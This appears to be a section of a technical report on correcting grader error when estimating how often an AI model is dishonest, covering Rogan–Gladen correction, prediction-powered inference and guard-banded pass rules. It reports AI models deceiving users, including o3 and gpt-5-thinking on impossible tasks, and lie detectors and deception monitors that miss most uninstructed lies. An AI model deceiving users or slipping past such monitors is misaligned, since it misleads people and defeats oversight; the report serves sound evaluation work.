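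Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. In the running example, a test using a grader with those error rates would need about 12,000 answers, the same as with a typical lenient grader (a = 4%, b = 75%). The first grader catches about twice as many defects, but its extra false alarms cancel the benefit. These rates come from code feedback and don't carry over to honesty, but they show how unreliable a grader's approval can be.

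The wording of the instructions can make a grader lenient on honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for GPT-4o on the same 200 replies from a model whose training had rewarded some undetected deception. The older set, from an earlier study by Cundy and Gleave, offered two labels. The newer set added an "ambiguous" label and a warning to watch for omissions. GPT-4o flagged 57.5% of the replies with the older instructions and 74.0% with the newer ones. A person who didn't know which instructions had produced which label judged the 33 disagreements and agreed with the newer label on 28. Many of the replies used euphemisms or changed the subject. In one, a museum's assistant told the curator that preparations for a gala were going smoothly, without mentioning that a prized vase was probably a fake.

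If the labels both versions agreed on were right, the older instructions missed about 20% of the deceptive replies, and the newer ones wrongly flagged about 9% of the honest ones. Cundy and Gleave had reported 91% agreement with human labels for the older version and 86% for the newer, though the extra category and the different samples may explain part of that difference. A buyer choosing by agreement score would have picked the version that missed more deception.

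The newer version's improvement varied by model. On 200 replies from the same model before that training, the two versions disagreed 27 times, and in 18 of those cases only the newer one raised a flag. The person judged only 9 of the 27 replies deceptive, so at least half of those 18 flags were wrong or doubtful.

Graders given identical instructions also differ in how readily they flag responses as deceptive. Asad and colleagues had three other models apply their rubric to 600 responses, half of which GPT-5 nano had flagged. The published agreement figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 280 of the 600, GPT-5.6 Luna about 270 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only about 150. Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. No one had established which responses were deceptive, so the figures can't show whether Gemini was too lenient or the others too strict. Even the two graders that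 agreed most may have made the same mistakes.

A difference in strictness matters less when a buyer only wants to rank models. For *EUDAIMONIA*, a test of harmful social behavior in chatbots such as flattery or posing as human, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three LLM graders judge the same responses from 26 models. Each grader made almost 90,000 judgments. The graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. But for every model, the violation rate was 2 to 13 percentage points higher when GPT-5.4 was the grader than when Claude Opus 4.6 was. Claude Opus 5.5 had a violation rate of 28.5% according to Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4, so with a limit of 35%, the choice between these graders would decide whether it passed.

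### When the labels themselves are doubtful

Every error rate so far is measured against reference labels that are treated as true, but such labels can be unstable. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The original labels came from simple signals, such as whether a model changed its answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed.

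The figure was 46% for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own. Many of the original labels in such settings seem to have recorded random variation. Suppose a model doesn't know which of two answers is right and picks one at random each time. If the tester asks once neutrally and once under pressure, the answers will conflict half of the time, and each conflict will look like a lie. If the tester instead asks three times neutrally and requires those three answers to match, one item in eight will produce an apparent lie. Repeating the neutral question, as MASK does, therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

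The 25% isn't an error rate for either set of labels, because the reviewer was another language model. Hopkins and colleagues found that GPT-5's labels were often closer to their own reading of some random samples, but they write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

A contradiction may also not be a lie. A model playing a company's press officer may deny a recall because the role calls for it, and it is debatable whether the model is then asserting something it believes to be false. Ren and colleagues address this by choosing scenarios in which a real audience could plausibly be misled, so that the intent to mislead is part of the setting and the grader doesn't have to detect it. Hopkins and colleagues are more doubtful, and suggest that taking on a role may change what the model believes. Human validation of the MASK grader can't settle this, because people who apply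 the same rule to the same replies will tend to agree with the grader whether or not the rule identifies lies. For a purchase, the buyer can settle it by writing into the contract that a false statement in an assigned role counts as dishonest.

Hopkins and colleagues report how well their detectors separate lies from honest answers as AUROC, the ranking score described earlier. AUROC doesn't give a and b either, because both depend on the threshold. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for human raters, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a d′ of 2.9, the same as for the example grader with a = 2% and b = 20%. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about lying. Smaller Gemma 3 models trained on half of the lie types reached 0.95 on those types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a detector in that lower range would miss 86% to 91%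 of lies.

A detector with an excellent overall score can still miss most lies of an unfamiliar kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. On DolusChat, the overall score was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. More than 90% of the deceptive replies in that test came from models instructed to deceive, and the detectors separated those from truthful replies almost perfectly. But of the lies told without that instruction, the detectors flagged only 9% for the smaller model and 2% for the larger. Some of these are questionable as lies, because the reply disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful version did. Even so, a buyer who estimates b from instructed lies could seriously underestimate how many uninstructed ones the grader will miss.

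## How is a measured dishonesty rate corrected for grading errors?

The apparent-rate formula, p* = a + (1 − a − b)p, starts from the true dishonesty rate and predicts how many answers the grader will flag. A buyer who has finished a test needs the reverse. They know the flagged rate, r, and want the true rate. Putting r in place of p* and solving for p gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

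The hat marks an estimate. Subtracting a removes the flags that even a perfectly honest model would get, and dividing by the slope, 1 − a − b, restores the differences in rates that grading errors shrank. If the example grader (a = 2%, b = 20%) flags 15 of 300 answers, r is 5% and the estimate is (5% − 2%)/0.78, or about 3.8%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM graders, but their formula is for the share of correct answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula for a failure rate, which is the formula above when the failure is dishonesty.

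### Estimates below zero

The estimate is negative whenever the grader flags a smaller share of answers than its false-alarm rate, a. With 300 answers and a = 2%, this happens at five flags or fewer. A perfectly honest model gets a negative estimate 44% of the time, and the model that is dishonest in 1% of its answers gets one 16% of the time.

Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal-disease surveys, states that a result below zero is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A negative estimate is a good reason to recheck a, but in a small sample, chance can produce one even when a is correct.

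The usual remedy for a negative corrected rate is to report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study that used an LLM to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. This is harmless for a single model, but it biases an average. Over many tests of 300 answers, a perfectly honest model would average 0.4% rather than zero, because the buyer has raised the negative results without lowering the positive ones. A buyer who plans to pool results should keep the negative numbers.

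### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Dividing by the slope magnifies random error along with the signal. A 95% interval for the 4% model after 300 answers is about ±2.2 percentage points with a perfect grader. With the example grader, it is ±3.2 points, even if the buyer knows a and b exactly.

In practice the buyer estimates a and b from a validation set, which adds more error. Suppose the set has m_h honest answers and m_d dishonest ones. In this report's notation, the interval that Lee and colleagues use is built on

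$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat{p})^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_h} + \hat{p}^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_d}}}{1-a-b}$$

The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the flagged rate, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Small samples need some adjustments. Before calculating anything, the buyer adds about two flagged and two unflagged answers to the test results, and one correct and one incorrect grade to each half of the validation set. This prevents a grader with no observed errors from looking certain to be perfect. The buyer then moves the centre of the interval by

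$$7.7\left(\hat{p}\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_d} - (1-\hat{p})\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_h}\right)$$

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. In every row below, the grader flags 5% of the model's answers and has observed error rates of 2% and 20%, so the simple estimate is always 3.8%.

| Answers graded | Honest validation answers | Dishonest validation answers | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 50 | 0% to 8.4% |
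| 3,000 | 200 | 50 | 0.4% to 6.3% |
| 3,000 | 200 | 500 | 0.4% to 6.1% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 2.6% to 5.4% |

Using ten times as many honest validation answers halves the interval, but the same increase in dishonest ones barely changes it, because the error in b is multiplied by p̂, which is small.

Lee and colleagues turn this imbalance into a rule for dividing a labeling budget between the two classes:

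$$\frac{m_h}{m_d} \approx \frac{1-r}{r}\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

For r = 5% and the example grader, the ratio of honest to dishonest answers is 6 to 1, so 700 labels would be split into 600 honest answers and 100 dishonest ones. The rule assumes an accurate grader, and minimizing the interval directly for the example grader gives a ratio of nearly 9 to 1. Since a and b are unknown at the start, the paper suggests a pilot of, for example, ten answers from each class. Ten is very few for a grader with rare false alarms. Even if none occur in ten honest answers, the estimated false-alarm rate is 8.3% after the paper's small-sample adjustment.

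In their simulations, with error rates of 10% and 30%, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the corrected rate can have a larger typical (root-mean-square) error than the raw one, a 2003 result from veterinary epidemiology that Fiedler (2026) cites in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In the running example, for the 4% model with 300 graded answers and the 200 and 50 validation answers from the table, this error is 1.7 points for the raw flagged rate and 2.1 for the corrected one. The buyer should still correct, because the raw rate's bias doesn't shrink as the test gets longer, but the corrected rate is hard to interpret without its interval.

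### Is the LLM grader worth using?

A buyer who has to pay people for validation labels could instead have them grade the model's answers directly and do without the LLM. Lee and colleagues work out when that is the better use of the money. They take a grader with the same error rate e for both classes, unlimited free LLM grades, and a random sample of answers for people to label. With a large sample, the corrected LLM estimate is the more precise one only if

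$$p(1-p) \ge \frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}$$

When half of all answers are dishonest, the grader's error rate e can be as high as 14.6%. It must be below 3.4% when 4% of answers are dishonest, and below 1% when 1% are. Roughly, the grader must make mistakes less often than a good model is dishonest. None of the LLM graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena preferences met this condition, although stronger graders came closer.

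This is discouraging for acceptance tests, where dishonesty should be rare. But a buyer can spread the cost of the labels over many models by reusing a and b, if they stay the same. Or the buyer can combine the human and LLM grades more efficiently.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main rival to the Rogan–Gladen correction does the second of these. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method for adding a large number of cheap machine predictions to a small number of trusted measurements. It never estimates a or b. For an honesty test, it works like this:

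1. The LLM grades a large random sample of the model's answers. Say it flags 512 of 10,000, or 5.12%.
2. People and the LLM both grade a second, smaller random sample from the same model and prompt list. Say people call 40 of 1,000 answers dishonest and the LLM flags 51.
3. The buyer subtracts the human rate from the LLM's rate in the small sample. The difference, 1.1 points, is called the rectifier, and it measures how much the LLM overstates dishonesty.
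4. The buyer subtracts the rectifier from the flagged rate in the large sample, which gives 4.02%.

The interval combines the uncertainty of the two samples:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2}{m} + \frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

Here m is the size of the small sample, and σ²_diff is the variance in that sample of the LLM's label minus the human label, with dishonest coded as 1 and honest as 0. If the LLM made 19 false alarms and 8 misses in the sample, the interval is 2.9% to 5.1%. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 2.8% to 5.2%, so the 10,000 LLM grades narrow the interval only slightly.

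A refinement called PPI++ improves on this by giving the LLM's grades a weight, λ:

$$\hat{p} = h + \lambda\,(r_{\text{large}} - r_{\text{small}})$$

where h is the human rate in the small sample and the two r's are the LLM's flagged rates. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the LLM. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The table compares the methods for the example grader, using 1,000 human labels on a random sample and 10,000 LLM grades. Each entry is the number of human labels that people working alone would need for the same precision.

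| Method | 1% model | 4% model |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 250 | 780 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 410 | 1,200 |
| PPI++, best λ | 1,250 | 1,780 |

The first two corrections waste most of the human effort for the 1% model, because false alarms far outnumber the few dishonest answers. The best weight for that model is only 0.26.

The order of the last three rows holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with randomly chosen labels and large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. They also tested the methods on human preferences between pairs of chatbots, using human labels for a tenth of the data, or roughly 40 to 50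 comparisons. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, covering nearly the whole possible range, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide.

Rogan–Gladen's one large advantage is that it works even when the validation set has the wrong mix of honest and dishonest answers. Suppose half of the validation answers are dishonest. The example grader will flag 41% of the whole set, so the rectifier is −9 points. Subtracting this from a flagged rate of 5.12% gives an estimate of 14.1% for a model whose true rate is 4%. Rogan–Gladen gives 4%, since a and b don't depend on the mix if the grader treats each answer alike. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators in simulations where the test and validation sets had different shares of correct answers, and only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

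The choice between PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen therefore depends on where the labels come from. If people have labeled a random sample of the tested model's own answers, the buyer should use PPI++. If the labels come from another model, or from a set built to contain many lies, only Rogan–Gladen is valid, and only if the grader has the same error rates on the answers in the acceptance test.

### OpenAI's deception monitor

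OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a measurement that needs this kind of correction. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and looked for replies that misrepresented that reasoning or what the model had done. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% from its successor, gpt-5-thinking. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%.

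Recall is 1 − b, so the miss rate is 16%. The false-alarm rate is harder to find because OpenAI doesn't state what share of the validation conversations were deceptive. If half were, a precision of 81% implies a false-alarm rate of 20%. If a tenth were, the rate is 2.2%, and if a twentieth were, it is 1.0%. On real traffic, the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, so its false-alarm rate there can't be 20%. Either fewer than about a tenth of the validation conversations were deceptive, or the honest ones were harder to judge than ordinary traffic. In the second case, the published precision doesn't apply to real use.

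The possible range for gpt-5-thinking is therefore about 0 to 2%. Correcting both flagged rates with b = 16% gives these results:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 3.2 points | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.3 points | 3.5 |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 3.3 points | 28 |

If the monitor's error rates are the same for both models, gpt-5-thinking deceives users a little over 3 percentage points less often than the other model. This difference hardly depends on a, because subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false alarms. The ratio depends heavily on a, so the figures don't establish whether OpenAI cut deception by half or by nine tenths. They also don't establish whether gpt-5-thinking would meet a 1% standard, because its true rate could be 2.5% or almost zero.

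Precision falls as deception becomes rarer, so with the same a and b it can't be 81% for both o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Multiplying each model's flagged rate by 81% and dividing by 84% gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. But if the precision is 81% for o3, it is only about 55% for gpt-5-thinking, whose corrected rate would then be 1.4%.

The assumption of equal error rates matters more than any of this. If the monitor wrongly flagged 3% of o3's honest responses and none of gpt-5-thinking's, the corrected rates would be 2.2% for o3 and 2.5% for gpt-5-thinking, making o3 slightly more honest. The two models would be equally honest if the monitor raised no false alarms but missed 63% of gpt-5-thinking's deception and 16% of o3's.

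Fiedler shows that such reversals happen with real graders. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an LLM grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (slope 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

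Other evidence supports the direction of the result for OpenAI's models. In tests where the task was partly impossible, gpt-5-thinking was deceptive far less often than o3: 17% compared with 47% on coding tasks, and 11% compared with 61% when the browsing tools were broken. An April 2026 addition to the system card reports that, on average, monitors could infer more from gpt-5-thinking's chain of thought than from o3's, so a much higher miss rate for the newer model is unlikely. A buyer could reasonably conclude that gpt-5-thinking was the more honest model, but would need more labels to estimate how honest it was.

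### Collecting validation labels

Rechecking a small sample would narrow the range considerably. People who reread 100 of gpt-5-thinking's flagged responses should find all of them deceptive if a = 0, about half if a = 1%, and about 5 if a = 2%. Rechecking flags takes little work, since there are few of them and a good share may be real.

Rechecking only the flagged answers can't reveal misses, though. Suppose the example grader grades 10,000 answers from the 4% model. It flags 512, of which 320 are dishonest, and passes 9,488, of which 80 are dishonest. A buyer who rechecks only the flags learns that the dishonesty rate is at least 3.2%, but learns nothing about b. The 80 misses are less than 1% of the passed answers, so a random sample of 500 passed answers would contain about 4. Finding 4 in 500 is consistent with about 20 to 190 misses among all the passed answers. The true dishonesty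 rate could then be from 3.4% to 5.1%, and the miss rate from 6% to 38%.

People should therefore regrade some flagged answers and some passed answers, without seeing the LLM's verdicts. They can check a larger share of the flagged answers if the buyer weights the results to compensate. In this example, each dishonest answer found among the 500 regraded passed answers represents about 19 passed answers. Pooling the two groups without weights would greatly overstate how common dishonesty is and make the LLM look better at catching it than it is.

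How many labels does it take to show that a grader is good enough? If the miss rate were 10%, the grader would catch 29 dishonest answers in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%). Catching 29 out of 29 therefore shows with 95% confidence that b is below 10%. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table:

| To show with 95% confidence that | Answers needed with no mistakes | Answers needed with one mistake |
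|---|---|---|
| b is below 20% | 14 dishonest | 22 dishonest |
| b is below 10% | 29 dishonest | 46 dishonest |
| b is below 5% | 59 dishonest | 93 dishonest |
| a is below 2% | 149 honest | 236 honest |
| a is below 1% | 299 honest | 473 honest |

These are minimums. A grader with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time, so a buyer who wants a good grader to pass this check needs a larger set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* validated its LLM on 70 positive and 94 negative items. Its measured false-alarm rate on the negatives was 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to 9%.

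Almost any random sample of a mostly honest model's answers supplies the honest answers needed, but finding enough dishonest ones takes much more labeling. At a 1% dishonesty rate, people would have to label 2,900 random answers to find 29 dishonest ones on average, and about 3,800 to be 95% sure of finding that many. At five minutes per answer, 2,900 labels take about 240 hours.

Testers rely on planted items, which can check LLM graders as well as human raters. Testers can make these items by asking a model a question, confirming that it knows the answer, and then instructing it to mislead the user. They can also rewrite an honest answer so that it contradicts its source. Planted answers should match real ones in length and format so that the grader can't use those features to pick them out.

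Planting lies changes the share of dishonest answers in the sample, so the results can be used in a Rogan–Gladen correction but not directly in prediction-powered inference. Planting also measures only the miss rate, b. The false-alarm rate should come from the tested model's own answers, since those include the ambiguous and hedged replies that a grader is likely to flag by mistake. A workable design for the running example might use 100 planted answers and 600 of the model's own, in line with Lee and colleagues' rule. The estimated miss rate can still be too low if the planted lies are easier to spot than the model's own.

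## How can a pass rule stay valid when the grader's error rates are only estimates?

Small mistakes in a grader's estimated error rates can make a pass rule invalid, as happened with the redesigned plan (745, 28). The buyer can guard against this by lowering the pass threshold, and should lower it further when there are fewer validation labels. Feng and colleagues worked out how far to lower it.

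### The corrected threshold

Suppose the contract limit is 4%. The LLM grader wrongly flagged 8 of 400 honest validation answers and missed 15 of 100 dishonest ones, so the estimates are a = 2% and b = 15%. The grader then grades 5,000 of the model's answers. The test has four steps.

1. **Presume that the model is bad.** The null hypothesis is that the true rate is at or above the limit, L, and the model passes only if the data reject this. As in traditional defence testing, the chance of a Type I error is therefore the consumer's risk. The buyer sets it at 5%.
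2. **Translate the limit.** The apparent-rate formula turns the limit into L* = a + (1 − a − b)L, which is 5.32% here.
3. **Add up the uncertainty.** The flagged rate, a and b each contribute a variance, as they did to the interval for the corrected rate.
4. **Subtract a margin.** The model passes if its flagged rate is below

$$T = L^{*} - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{L^{*}(1-L^{*})}{n} + L^{2}\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_d} + (1-L)^{2}\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_h}}$$

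As before, n is the number of graded answers, and m_d and m_h are the numbers of dishonest and honest validation answers. In the example, the margin is 1.24 points and T is about 4.1%, so the model passes with 203 flags or fewer. The three terms under the root are very unequal:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, from 5,000 graded answers | 0.0000101 | 18% |
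| Miss rate, from 100 dishonest answers | 0.0000020 | 4% |
| False-alarm rate, from 400 honest answers | 0.0000452 | 79% |

A buyer who left out the last two terms, treating the estimates as exact, would set the threshold at 4.8%. The 4% model would then pass about 23% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Adding honest answers to the validation set helps the most, as it does for the corrected rate. The last column below converts each threshold into the true dishonesty rate at which a model passes about half of the time.

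| Change to the example | Threshold | True rate that passes about half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 dishonest validation answers instead of 100 | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| 50,000 graded answers instead of 5,000 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 4,000 honest validation answers instead of 400 | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| a and b known exactly | 4.8% | 3.4% |

### The price of not knowing a and b

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the first and last rows the "Oracle Gap", after an imaginary tester who knows the error rates exactly. The vendor pays for it. These are the chances of passing in the example, averaged over the validation sets that the buyer might happen to draw:

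| True rate | a and b known exactly | a and b estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99% |
| 2% | 100% | 77% |
| 3% | 85% | 24% |
| 4% | 5% | 3% |

The 4% model passes slightly less than 5% of the time, which was the intended rate. Most wrong passes happen when the validation set overstates a. That overestimate raises the translated limit, but it also widens the margin.

The rule is sometimes less cautious than this. According to the paper's abstract, it controls the Type I error in finite samples, but the paper's theorem gives a rate of 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. If the buyer had 4,000 honest validation answers but only 10 dishonest ones, the grader would catch all ten about one time in five. The estimated miss rate and its variance would then both be zero, as if the buyer were certain that the grader never misses. The 4% model would pass about 10% of the time,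 twice the intended rate.

In the paper's simulations, with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 LLM grades, the consumer's risk stayed at or below about 5%, even when the grader wrongly flagged half or more of the acceptable answers. With such graders, though, good models often failed. The researchers also tested small models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. The test again controlled the consumer's risk, and with a capable grader it passed good models more often than a test using human labels alone. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better still, and no method beat the oracle. These experiments support the method but provide little evidence about a 4% limit, since the simulated limit was 25% and the hate-speech classifier in the paper's worked examples was wrong 41% of the time.

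In one of those examples, a small validation set let a classifier pass when it should have failed the 30% limit. The set had 25 tweets, and the grader wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 that the classifier had labeled correctly. This gave an estimated false-alarm rate of 53%, which raised the translated limit to 67%, and the classifier passed with a flagged rate of 45%. In three other samples of 25 tweets, the same grader's estimated false-alarm rates were 0%, 8% and 16%.

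A buyer who already knows something about the grader can narrow the gap by restricting a and b to a plausible range. Feng and colleagues found that this let more good models pass, especially with fewer than 50 human labels, but a wrong range can make the test too lenient. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, some of the same researchers take the range from the validation data and estimate the failure rate and both error rates together. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence. The method adds some bias but reduces random error, so it suits a buyer who wants a good estimate but not one who has promised a fixed consumer's risk.

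### Rare failures

Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the validation set is extremely small, and suggest exact (Clopper–Pearson) bounds instead. Antibody surveys have the same problem, because few people test positive and the test's error rates are estimates. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) compared several 95% intervals in simulations. Most worked when 10% of people had antibodies, but at 0.4% only the exact method and one version of the bootstrap (a resampling method) did. However, exact methods give wider intervals, as *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) also found.

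A simple exact rule for the example splits the 5% risk equally among a lower bound for a, an upper bound for b, and the count of flags. These bounds are the safe ones for the buyer because a low a and a high b both make the translated limit stricter. With 8 false alarms in 400 and 15 misses in 100, the bounds are about 0.8% and 24%, and the threshold falls from 4.1% to about 3.2%. At that threshold, a 1% model usually passes and a 2% model usually fails.

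An LLM grader with ordinary error rates is impractical for much lower limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, with perfect grading, a test needs more than 2,995 prompts to give a model that fails on 0.1% of them less than a 5% chance of a clean result. Experts could label that many answers, though it would be a lot of work. With the example grader and the corrected threshold, the buyer would need about 77,000 honest validation answers to give a perfectly honest model a 50% chance of passing at a 0.1% limit. The grader's false alarms are 20 times as common as the failures the buyer is looking for, so the buyer would have to know the false-alarm rate *a* almost exactly.

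### When human labels alone do better

As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the buyer may do better to skip the LLM, here by having people label 500 random answers from the model. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when their test is the better of the two, assuming unlimited LLM grades and a random validation sample:

$$(1-a-b)^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{L^{2}\,b(1-b)}{p} + \frac{(1-L)^{2}\,a(1-a)}{1-p}\right]$$

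For a model with a true rate of 2%, the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 1.46, so the LLM grader fails the condition. Of the 1.46, misses account for 0.52 and false alarms for 0.94.

The false-alarm part is large because a and p are both 2%. Estimating a 2% false-alarm rate from honest answers takes about as many labels as estimating a 2% dishonesty rate directly, so the buyer saves essentially no labels and still has to allow for misses. With b at 15%, the condition holds only if a is about 0.4% or less.

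The miss part is large because 500 random answers from this model contain only about 10 dishonest ones. An enriched validation set like the one in the example, with 100 dishonest answers and 400 honest ones, cuts that part from 0.52 to 0.05. The false-alarm part rises to 1.15 because the set has fewer honest answers. The total is 1.20, which is still too high, and even the best split of 500 labels gives 1.13. However, enrichment makes the condition easier for a better grader to meet, because it raises the upper limit on a to 1.1%.

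The algebra holds up except for one shortcut, which favors the human-only test. The proof calculates that test's margin from the model's true rate, 2%, but the tester doesn't know the true rate and has to use the limit, 4%, as the paper's own procedure does. The correct margin is wider. With 500 labels, it lowers the 2% model's chance of passing from about 94% to 79%. The comparison is then much closer than 0.69 against 1.20 suggests:

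| Test | Human labels | 2% model passes | 4% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, at most 12 dishonest answers | 500 random | 79% | 4% |
| Corrected threshold, 5,000 LLM grades | 100 dishonest, 400 honest | 77% | 3% |
| PPI++, 5,000 LLM grades | 500 random | 97% | 5% |

The corrected threshold does no better than human grading alone because the buyer uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. In a random sample, the labels are also direct evidence about the model. PPI++, the weighted form of prediction-powered inference, uses them for both purposes.

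The corrected threshold is more useful when one validation set serves several models. If the buyer splits 500 human labels evenly between two models, a 2% model passes the human-only test only 44% of the time. If the buyer instead uses all 500 labels as a shared validation set, the 2% model still passes the corrected test 77% of the time, provided that the grader's error rates are the same for both models. But if the shared set happens to overstate *a*, every test based on it will be too lenient.

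### How many labels can an LLM grader save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a grader is right no more often than the tested model, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds however many answers the LLM grades.

In a test of honesty, "right no more often" is a comparison between the grader's accuracy and the share of the model's answers that are honest. The example grader labels 97.7% of the 2% model's answers correctly, which sounds excellent, but the model is honest 98% of the time. The ceiling therefore applies. The exact saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the grader's labels and the true ones:

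$$\text{label multiplier} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^{2}}, \qquad \rho^{2} = \frac{p(1-p)(1-a-b)^{2}}{p^{*}(1-p^{*})}$$

This LLM grader helps less when the model is more honest. It can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.3 for the 1% model, 1.6 for the 2% model and 2.1 for the 4% model. The last figure exceeds 2 because the grader's accuracy on that model's answers, 97.5%, is above 96%.

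Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies. The possible saving was below a factor of two in nearly all cases, and often well below. With yes-or-no grades, the exception came when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. A related theorem allows larger savings when the grader is more accurate. For example, if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the saving is at most a factor of four.

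*The RAT* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a test of systems that look up documents before answering. Its grader, GPT-4o mini, had high false-alarm rates, and even a large number of its labels could not replace a modest number of human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends replacing human ratings only where the stakes are low and the thing being rated is well defined, conditions that few buyers would say honesty meets.

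### Who bears the uncertainty?

Laboratories that check products against a limit have long had to decide what to do when a measurement is too close to the limit to be conclusive. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is called the guard band. In the example, the tolerance limit is 4%, which corresponds to 5.32% of answers being flagged. The acceptance limit is 4.1% flagged, and the guard band is the 1.24-point margin.

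The guide describes three kinds of decision rule:

- **Simple acceptance**, also called shared risk, has no guard band. An item passes if its measured value is within the tolerance limit, and near the limit the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%.
- **Guarded acceptance** puts the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, so the seller bears the uncertainty. The default rule in ISO 14253-1, a standard for manufactured parts, uses a guard band of two standard uncertainties.
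- **Guarded rejection** puts the acceptance limit outside the tolerance limit, so the buyer bears the uncertainty. The guide's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h, where police with a radar accurate to 2% would issue tickets only from about 107 km/h, to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

Applied to the example, with the same validation set and the same 5,000 answers, the rules give very different results:

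| Decision rule | Passes if flagged rate is below | 2% model passes | 4% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance, 2 standard uncertainties | 3.8% | 60% | 1% |
| Guarded acceptance, 1.645 (the corrected threshold) | 4.1% | 77% | 3% |
| Simple acceptance | 5.3% | 99% | 48% |
| Guarded rejection, 1.645 | 6.6% | 100% | 91% |

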